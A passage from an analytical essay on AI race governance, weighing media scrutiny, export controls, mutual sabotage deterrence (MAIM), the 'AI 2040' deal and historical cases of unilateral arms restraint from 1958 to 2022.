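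The link between public concern and government policy is also weak. A government gives up much less by setting up a safety institute than by surrendering a lead in AI, so it may set one up even if it puts the harm from losing control of AI far below the level at which it would pause. American policy after January 2025 moved towards fewer rules even though polls showed widespread worry. A moratorium would also depend on what Chinese leaders believe, which surveys of Americans don't measure.

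Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the cost of losing control as an objective fact and leaves each side's beliefs about it to future work. Their prediction also assumes that everything else stays the same. But as AI improves, governments may see a larger prize and a better chance of winning it, as well as a greater danger. Rising concern makes a moratorium more likely if the perceived danger grows faster than the perceived benefit of winning, and the paper does not measure either.

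### Can the press act as a regulator?

Journalists can also affect a developer by damaging its reputation. In 2024, Google adjusted its AI search feature after a post about the feature recommending glue on pizza went viral. The same year, the news site Vox exposed OpenAI contract terms that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed them.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, study whether media scrutiny could replace formal rules. Their model has users, developers, regulators and commentators (journalists and other opinion leaders). Commentators can pay to investigate whether a product is safe, or guess without paying. Users either follow the commentators' advice or never adopt the product. Scrutiny can then act as soft regulation, because an unsafe developer loses its customers.

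The payoffs imply two conditions. First, enough users must follow commentators' advice to make investigating worthwhile. Suppose that a commentator gains 1 in reputation from correct advice and loses 1 from wrong advice, and that guesses are wrong half the time. If every user follows the advice, investigating is worthwhile when it costs less than 0.5 × 2 = 1. If only 30% do, the limit falls to 0.3. Second, developers must expect enough scrutiny. If winning a customer is worth 4, making the product safe costs 1 and no regulator is doing its job, developers gain from making it safe only when more than a quarter of commentators investigate. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that good governance depends on managing the incentives and costs of high-quality commentary.

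Commentators in the model can also investigate regulators, which lets users learn whether a regulator is doing its job. This helps users only if there is a regulator worth trusting, so such scrutiny supports regulation but cannot replace it.

A companion paper, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), models AI development without regulators, where users choose between a reliable outlet that costs money and a free one that guesses. If everyone followed an outlet that was right 90% of the time, and each sale was worth 0.4, a developer would make safe products as long as safety cost less than 0.32. At 60% accuracy, the limit would be 0.08. In the paper's simulations, where many users ignore the reliable outlet, safe development broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25.

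Scrutiny can also fade when it succeeds, because users stop paying for reliable news and adopt everything once most products are safe. Unsafe developers then exploit them until good journalism becomes valuable again, and the cycle repeats. In the main version of the model, 38.6% of more than a million starting points led instead to a permanent collapse, in which every developer was unsafe and nobody adopted AI. In simulations where people sometimes tried new strategies at random, the system could escape that state.

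These results cover harm to a product's users, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note. Customers have much less power over a race to build superintelligence. They cannot boycott a model that a company uses only internally, and a product can be safe for them while its developer takes large risks with the next one. A cycle of complacency is tolerable when the result is a bad search answer, but a catastrophe during a careless phase could leave no chance to correct the mistake.

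Information campaigns may not be enough even for harm to users. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) supports public campaigns about chatbot addiction and the loss of skills through overuse, but also considers regulation necessary. Companies have no apparent financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

### When information is enough

An information campaign can replace regulation when every developer that matters already prefers joint restraint and can soon see whether the others are holding back. The developers then lack only confidence that the others will hold back too. That confidence is harder to achieve as the number of developers grows, because a single unconvinced developer can keep advancing the frontier.

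A law does not need every developer's consent. Where racing is still a developer's best reply, campaigners can do more by persuading voters and officials than by persuading developers, because fines, limits or inspections can change the payoffs. The 2026 statement took this approach by calling on the US government to develop tools that no company could supply alone. Such campaigns can lead to regulation, although officials may stop at summits and research institutes, as most did after 2023.

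Publicity is most likely to do harm in a close, decisive race between hostile rivals, if it shows each of them that a small cut in safety could bring victory. Campaigners could reduce this risk by publishing evidence of the dangers, and inspectors by reporting whether each side is keeping to agreed limits, without revealing who is ahead. But companies publish their capability test scores when they release a model, so much of the information that could make the race more dangerous is already public.

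## Can sabotage, export controls or threats take the place of regulation?

A state that cannot persuade its rival to slow down can try to slow it without its consent. The mildest method is to deny the rival access to AI chips or the machines that make them. Cyber sabotage goes further because it damages a project already under way. A state can also threaten to attack the project unless it stops. The most extreme step is preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. All of these methods are forms of escalation, although a state can combine them with slowing its own developers.

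Even a successful threat would not remove the need for domestic rules. A warning from Beijing does not bind a company in California, so if it frightened the US government, the government would still have to make the company stop.

### When is it worth striking first?

Suppose a state fears that a rival will use advanced AI to dominate it. Let c be the cost of striking the rival's project, including any retaliation. Let p be the chance that the rival will dominate it if it does nothing, and L the loss it would then suffer. It strikes if

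c < p × L

Suppose a state loses 2 if it strikes and risks losing 10 if it waits. It strikes when it puts the chance of losing 10 above 2/10, or 20%. At 30%, it expects to lose 3 by waiting, so it strikes. At 10%, it expects to lose only 1, so it waits.

This assumes that a strike always works. If it had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, then at p = 0.3 it would avert an expected loss of 1.5 instead of 3, and the state would wait. A small risk of nuclear war has a larger effect. If a strike carried a 5% chance of a war with a loss of 100, c would rise from 2 to 7 and the threshold from 20% to 70%.

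Researchers disagree about how likely governments are to start a preventive war over advanced AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND among those who think it least likely, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang among those who think it most likely.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

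Under MAIM, a state holds back because it expects its rivals to wreck its project before it is finished. They would do so because the state might dominate them if the project succeeded, and because they too would suffer if the state lost control of the AI.

Such a standoff can hold only if each side can see the other's projects and disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think both are possible today, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that give off a lot of heat, most labs have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. Each side must also know what would provoke an attack. Their main red line is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Finally, both sides need steps short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder that runs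 from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and they suggest building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, and Tan gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a first strike despite that threat. If the strike brings the attacker a loss of 1, has a 10% chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and otherwise provokes retaliation that adds a loss of 20, the prize must exceed (1 + 0.9 × 20)/0.1 = 190. If the loss from retaliation is 40, the prize must exceed 370. In Tan's AGI race, nobody can retaliate against a finished AI, so a worse disaster does not discourage anyone from deploying first. MAIM tries to avoid this problem by stopping the project earlier, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that it rests on preemption and does not need retaliation at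 all.

But if rivals only destroy the project, the state that tried has lost little more than the money it spent. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 1 and is worth 10 if it succeeds. The bid is worth making whenever its chance of escaping sabotage is above 10%. Iskander Rehman and colleagues made a similar objection, that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or its rivals sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to go on. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and other states would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning.

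### Would the threats work?

AI improves in small steps, which are harder to identify than a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would lead China to attack if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid.

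The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a blackout, while the full automation of AI research could easily go unnoticed. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and an outside observer might not see when people stopped contributing to the research.

Whether sabotage works also depends on how long a recursion takes. David Abecassis argued that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. A rival that needed two months to detect a recursion and two more to disrupt it could stop one that took a year but not one that took three months.

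A state might also attack by mistake. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, but they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence, which would lower c. If c fell from 2 to 1, the threshold for striking would fall from 20% to 10%, and a false alarm that raised p to 15% would be enough to cause an attack.

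Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to carry out its threat. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than attack. An attack might also achieve little, since the owner could rebuild the data centre or move the work elsewhere.

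Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that superintelligence would bring domination, partly because well-protected nuclear forces could survive. In a reply beneath their article, a defender of the proposal accepts that states would have less reason to attack if the gap between them stayed small. The defender also counts theft as a mild form of sabotage, because a stolen model narrows the gap.

MAIM conflicts with good computer security, because measures that keep a model from being stolen usually also make it harder to sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. A developer that followed this advice would also leave its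 models more exposed to criminals and terrorists, unless it could block them without also blocking rival states.

Other researchers propose making AI projects harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient, so that rivals have less to gain by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States hides and hardens its projects and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

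Some of the dispute comes from reading MAIM in two ways. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the forecast that states will sabotage each other from the recommendation that they should keep their projects open to sabotage. The forecast could be right even if the recommendation is bad.

### Threats as part of a deal: "Plan A"

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in the summer of 2026 and also known as Plan A, uses the threat of destruction to enforce an agreement. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries agree on a verified slowdown, and AI companies reveal everything except the trained models.

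Governments in the scenario can see almost all the computing power in use. Each of the two powers can also destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own in doing so. The scenario's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Under MAIM, by contrast, states start with threats they can make alone and may reach an agreement later.

Under this arrangement, a state that carries out the threat loses its own AI industry. If that industry is worth 4 and the loss from domination is 10, the strike condition implies that the state will carry out the threat only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%. If its economy comes to depend on AI so much that the industry is worth 8, the threshold rises to 80%. The threat then deters an obvious bid for dominance but hardly any lesser breach.

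Someone might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to safety. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a case in which China comes to depend less on AI chips than the United States does, and so might gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips. It mainly objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. When the two governments in the scenario disagree about a new training method, their leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a mutual ban. The critique compares this to repeating the Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals.

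One of the scenario's authors replied that mutual vulnerability and openness about research would improve on the present situation even without a procedure for settling disputes, and invited better proposals. The reply is fair, but governments would have to accept the vulnerability before knowing how they would settle disputes, which makes the deal harder to sign.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports that the plan's own authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening and, if the deal is made, about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that an American president could not simply impose it, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, and Congress and the courts have their own powers.

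Plan A depends heavily on regulation, since each country's regulators have to make its companies comply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the scenario should perhaps have included serious domestic rules before the deal. He thinks China is more likely to agree if the United States has already put a good version of the rules into practice.

### Can the United States promise not to dominate?

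A state that fears a preventive attack can also try to lower p, its rival's estimate of the danger. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. This restraint applies to how a country uses powerful AI, so the United States could practise it while developing AI at full speed.

Their formal model assumes the hardest case, in which the United States is certain to gain an overwhelming advantage. The rival is unsure only whether the US government is restrained or aggressive. If the rival would lose 2 by striking and 10 by being dominated, it strikes when it thinks the government is more than 20% likely to be aggressive.

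In practice, a rival would be unsure about more than this. Suppose it sees a 75% chance that AI can bring such an advantage, an 80% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that Washington would use it to trample others. Then p is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the rival strikes. Washington can prevent the strike by lowering the last probability below one-third, compared with one-fifth in the hardest case.

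A government could not convince a rival of its restraint by spending money on a gesture, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more to look restrained. A restrained government that would lose 2 in a war would pay up to 2 to prevent one. An aggressive government that would lose the same amount in a war, but expected to gain 50 from domination, would pay up to 52 to avoid the war and keep its chance to dominate.

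In this example, a penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is at least 50. Public opinion may not lead to one that large, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer have the power to. The next president might also have different goals, so even a sincere promise could lose its value.

Patell and Guest suggest layering several measures. The last three in the table depend on technology or political concessions that they consider speculative.

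| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Shows consistent aims and reveals when trust is failing | An aggressive government could say the same things |
| Rules on sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would be more likely to refuse to help with trampling | Training does not always work, and the government could remove the rules |
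| Restrained officials and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | Makes a reckless decision less likely | Officials change, and new oversight might suggest that new weapons are coming |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Makes a surprise attack politically costlier | An attack could be over before the law applied |
| AI chips held in a foreign country | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked | Their value may be small beside the gains from domination |
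| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | The United States could not use them to strike first | Someone might deceive the sensors, or build weapons without the limit |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | Punishes an attack without anyone having to decide | A false alarm could be disastrous |

A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an AI-enabled first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

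The measures available now are weak evidence of good intentions, and Patell and Guest accept that no single one would be enough. The measures could still prevent a war if the rival is close to its threshold for going to war. They would do little to reassure a rival that is sure the United States wants to dominate it and will soon be able to. Washington could not reassure its rivals by leaving AI to private companies either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

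### What have export controls achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls as a form of nonproliferation, in which governments would track chips to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Holding back China is a different aim, and the evidence on whether controls achieve it is mixed.

Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from matching an OpenAI model in early 2025. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind that April, and later estimates put it seven or eight months behind. The methods differed, so these figures do not show that China fell further behind. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have caught up, or they might have trailed by about as much. If Anthropic is right that gaps in the controls helped them stay close, stricter enforcement could slow them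 more.

Controls have also provoked retaliation. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Ten days later, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, the metals that chipmakers and many other industries need. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, both governments suspended these measures for a year. Each side could hurt the other, and the controls became something to trade, but the bargain put no limits on AI development. Beijing also rejected Amodei's plan for a slowdown, which included tighter chip controls.

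The Plan A author who answered the critique argued that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. By that logic, export controls that work make a slowdown more attractive to Beijing and less attractive to Washington. But according to the critique, China probably doesn't see itself as falling behind, since it leads in batteries, robots, electricity generation and many other industries.

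Slowing the follower gives the leader more time to spend on caution, though it does not by itself delay the frontier. Greater hostility could cancel the benefit of that extra time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Controls that raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore lower safety from 60% to 50%.

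### If both sides sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate. But if the game is played only once, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage.

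An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each country's AI programme is worth 5, and sabotage takes 4 from the victim and gives 1 to the saboteur. The right-hand column adds a shared danger, such as an accident or the spread of dangerous AI, that takes 2 from each country if either sabotages the other.

| Payoff to a country | No shared danger | Shared danger of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages (R) | 5 | 5 |
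| Sabotage alone (T) | 6 | 4 |
| Be sabotaged alone (S) | 1 | −1 |
| Both sabotage (P) | 2 | 0 |

Sabotage is a country's best reply to anything its rival does, unless the two face a shared danger. That danger makes the game a stag hunt, in which two countries that trust each other can leave each other's programmes alone.

Root then adds to the basic game powerful new weapons that come from AGI, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising because in the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, players who could respond to each other had more reason to hold back. Repetition may instead give them less reason to when damage from one round leaves the victim weaker in the next. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such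 as misuse, AI that does not do what its makers intend, and the spread of dangerous systems. That cooperation would support nonproliferation.

This result is awkward for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will prevent a reckless race without anyone having to carry it out. In Root's model, the players do carry out sabotage, and both end up poorer than if they had cooperated. Which outcome is more realistic depends largely on whether a state can credibly promise to leave a rival alone as long as the rival stays within agreed limits, since a rival that will be attacked anyway gains nothing by complying.

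### Escalation and restraint compared

| Measure | Delay gained | Risk of war | Effect on a later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips | Slows the follower, and the frontier only if the leader also slows | Low at first, but higher if the rival fears falling far behind | Gives both sides something to trade, but invites retaliation |
| Cyber sabotage | Lasts until the victim repairs or moves the project | Moderate, since the victim may retaliate | May force talks or drive projects into hiding |
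| Threats of attack | Lasts as long as the rival believes them | High if red lines are unclear | Could enforce a deal, but only with inspections |
| Preventive war | Perhaps years, if the attack succeeds | Certain | Probably ends cooperation for a long time |
| Slowing domestic developers | Up to about a year, by the AI Futures Project's estimate | Low, and it may calm a worried rival | Tests rules that a treaty could copy, but may give away bargaining power |
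| Promising not to use AI to dominate | None | Lower, if the rival believes it | Builds trust, if the government keeps its word |

These are judgements, since nobody has tried the harsher measures against a major AI programme. Sabotaging one side's projects also shifts the lead more than it slows AI. If China disabled the leading American project and had its own project six months behind, the frontier would move again within six months unless somebody stopped the Chinese project too.

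Chip denial may be less safe than it looks, because a control that widened the American lead could raise China's estimate of p. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 10, an increase from 15% to 25% would make a state strike instead of waiting. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes almost all of the most advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

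Iran's nuclear programme is the nearest precedent for using most of these measures in turn. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges but only delayed the programme. After years of sanctions, Iran accepted limits and inspections in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. Patell and Guest note that under the deal, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a reported breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its programme, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed its nuclear sites. Pressure helped to produce an agreement but did not make it last, and Iran had far less power to strike back than China would.

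## What happened when states gave up weapons or tests without waiting for their rivals?

In 1961, the Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in nuclear testing, a decision that looked like proof that rivals exploit restraint. Six weeks later, in October, the psychologist Charles Osgood urged a student disarmament group at Harvard to keep pressing for unilateral steps. He thought halting the arms race might require the same psychology that drove it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961).

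Osgood's 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, describes an arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke equal threats from the other. Osgood proposed reversing the spiral through graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a small concession, invites its rival to match it, and carries it out on schedule even if the rival has promised nothing. The rival must be able to verify the step, and the state must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate if attacked. If the rival reciprocates, the state can take a riskier step next, and if not, it tries other small steps for a while.

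Under these rules, a state loses little if its step goes unanswered, but a rival may dismiss a low-risk step as propaganda. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concluded that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A step is then convincing when a state with bad intentions would find it too risky to take.

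Suppose a state sees an even chance that its rival will match a concession. If the rival does, a well-meaning state gains 6, while a state that still hopes to win the arms race gains only 2. If the rival exploits the concession, both kinds of state lose the same amount. A step that risks a loss of 1 doesn't help the rival distinguish between them, because both would take it. A step that risks 4 is reassuring, because only the well-meaning state would take it, and a step that risks 8 is too dangerous for either. If the chance of a match is only 20%, only steps that risk between 0.5 and 1.5 are reassuring. This supports Osgood's advice to start small when trust is low.

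The method fails if the state with bad intentions has more to gain from being believed. Patell and Guest raise this problem about a country that expects to dominate others with AI.

Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed many of those troops. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, note that researchers have done little empirical work on how well-meaning states build trust. Most of the evidence comes from a few famous cases.

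### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the pause took hold after seven months and "many hurried tests". President Eisenhower offered in August to suspend American tests, and the Soviet Union accepted a week later. American scientists spent September and October in Nevada completing as much of their programme as they could. The American pause began on 31 October, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November, though no treaty bound either side.

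Both sides gave up tests that their weapons designers needed to develop new warheads. Burr and Montford (2003) describe the pressure on Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, to allow tests of small battlefield weapons. By July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one in a Gallup poll.

Other countries could detect the fallout from an explosion in the air, but they could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. Moscow refused to let inspectors visit suspicious sites. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) suggests that Moscow feared spies would discover how far it had exaggerated its arsenal.

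The pause in nuclear testing held for nearly three years. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume, and it carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy complained that Moscow had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. Those preparations were secret, and monitors listening for explosions could not detect them.

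The United States tested underground on 15 September 1961, about two weeks after the Soviet tests began, but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The Soviet Union gained a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing, which was a real advantage but left the American nuclear arsenal intact.

Kennedy tried again in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline within ten days and completed a treaty banning all but underground tests in about six weeks. According to Russia Matters, each then announced cuts in military spending and in the production of bomb material, without negotiating the details. This sequence looks much like GRIT. But the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and they could go on developing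 warheads by testing underground.

### Biological weapons, 1969

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare and limited American research to defences such as vaccines. The United States then destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. It gave up little military power, because it could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. It also had a selfish reason to discourage germ weapons, since poor countries could afford them more easily than nuclear ones.

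The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that the Soviet Union had its own proposal before the United Nations that autumn to ban chemical and biological weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it.

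The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A defector revealed the scale of the country's biological weapons programme in 1989, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

The Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated for about two decades, which makes this the best example for critics of restraint. But this does not show that the American decision caused the Soviet build-up. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so the American decision, which Moscow could not check, had not reassured them. The secret programme gave the Soviet Union no obvious advantage in the Cold War, and it created pathogens and expertise that endangered everyone, including Soviet citizens.

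### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Bush acted without a treaty but challenged Moscow to take comparable steps. Gorbachev answered eight days later. Bush announced further measures on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin responded the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes this as the largest reduction in so short a time in American nuclear history.

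NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear security, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 short-range weapons, but says that the lack of verification makes it hard to know how fully they complied. Some steps were also not final. Civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping many warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010.

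The nuclear cuts that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 are the clearest case of a rival quickly matching a large step, but they are weaker evidence that the American step caused the Soviet one. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, find that Moscow's reasons for accepting were close to Washington's. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments feared that someone else might get hold of Soviet warheads. The Warsaw Pact had also dissolved, so many of the weapons no longer had a plausible target.

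### Anti-satellite tests, 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile launched from the ground, creating more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. The following April, the United States promised not to conduct such tests. By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same promise, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

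The United States gave up little when it pledged not to run destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had not run one since 2008, and debris from such tests threatens American satellites as much as anyone else's. The pledge still allows it to develop anti-satellite missiles and even to use them in war. Missile-defence interceptors can often destroy satellites too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a missile with a range of 2,000 km can typically lift the same payload about 1,000 km straight up, high enough to reach many satellites.

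Other countries could easily detect a breach of the US pledge not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, because they can track the debris. But Russia and China never made the same pledge, and both voted against a United Nations resolution supporting it, which passed by 155 votes to 9. Neither country is publicly known to have carried out such a test since the US pledge. This is weak evidence that the pledge influenced them, because China's last known test was in 2007, 15 years before the United States made it.

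The rivalry has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. In September 2026, the United States acknowledged for the first time that it had weapons in orbit (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons*, 2026). The next month, China fired a weapon from a satellite. ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) cites sources saying the test left no dangerous debris. In *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test*, Altman (2026) quotes an American commander who said that China had tried to hide the test behind a missile launch from the ground.

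The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* argues that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little it values. It also points out that any American administration could drop the pledge, because Congress has never made it law. In 1985, two years after Moscow announced a halt of its own, Congress did bar American tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union held off. The next year, President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

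### The four cases compared

| What the state gave up | Value to that state | Visibility of cheating | Ease of reversal | Rival's gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | High, for designing new warheads | Good for tests in the air, poor for small underground tests and preparations | Weeks underground, months in the air | A head start of some months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low, beside nuclear weapons | Very poor | Slow, after it had destroyed its stocks | Small, as long as the victim could retaliate |
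| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Low and falling | Poor | Easy for stored warheads, hard for dismantled ones | Small, since both sides kept long-range weapons |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Very good | Immediate | Small |

These ratings are judgements, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of four features. But the cases do show that rivals don't always exploit restraint, since the Soviet Union matched the American steps of 1991 within days.

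Being able to check whether a rival was also holding back mattered less than one might expect. The 1991 reductions went ahead without inspections because neither side had much use for the weapons, and the test moratorium collapsed even though atmospheric tests were easy to detect. Rivals can also value the same weapon differently. The United States saw little use in the biological weapons it gave up, but the Soviet Union wanted them enough to break a treaty.

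Making a step hard to reverse protects against the state that took it changing its mind, but not against its rival cheating. Even a treaty may offer limited protection. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with how countries might leave AI agreements, cites that suspension.

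### The cases that history forgets

These cases are a poor sample because people remember them for being dramatic. Suppose states had tried unilateral restraint 40 times and their rivals had matched it 8 times, or 20% of the time. If historians wrote about 6 of the 8 successes but only 4 of the 32 failures, restraint would seem to have worked in 6 of 10 cases, or 60% of the time.

A lesser-known failure began in August 1985, when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. Sceptics also point to the 1970s. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union built weapons whether the United States built them or cut back. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that supports stronger nuclear forces, disputes the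 idea that American restraint leads other nuclear powers to hold back. It traces that idea to critics of American weapons programmes in the early 1960s.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which compares AI with earlier arms control, notes that states early in the twentieth century wanted to limit submarines, air-delivered weapons and poison gas but could not make the limits work once they were at war. It also lists weapons that states have held back from without any formal agreement, including neutron bombs and some kinds of bayonet. Such restraint seldom becomes well known, so the record may leave out some successes. Some failures may also be recorded as successes, since someone studying the biological weapons ban in 1985 could have thought it was working.

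A more serious bias is that states tend to give up things they can do without. In all four cases, the state that held back also had reasons that did not depend on its rival. Fear of fallout had turned many people against nuclear tests in the 1950s, and the later steps reduced the danger from cheap germ weapons, stray warheads and debris. A state with such reasons may be better off stopping even if its rival continues, so its decision is weak evidence of what would happen if stopping required a large sacrifice.

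### How frontier AI compares

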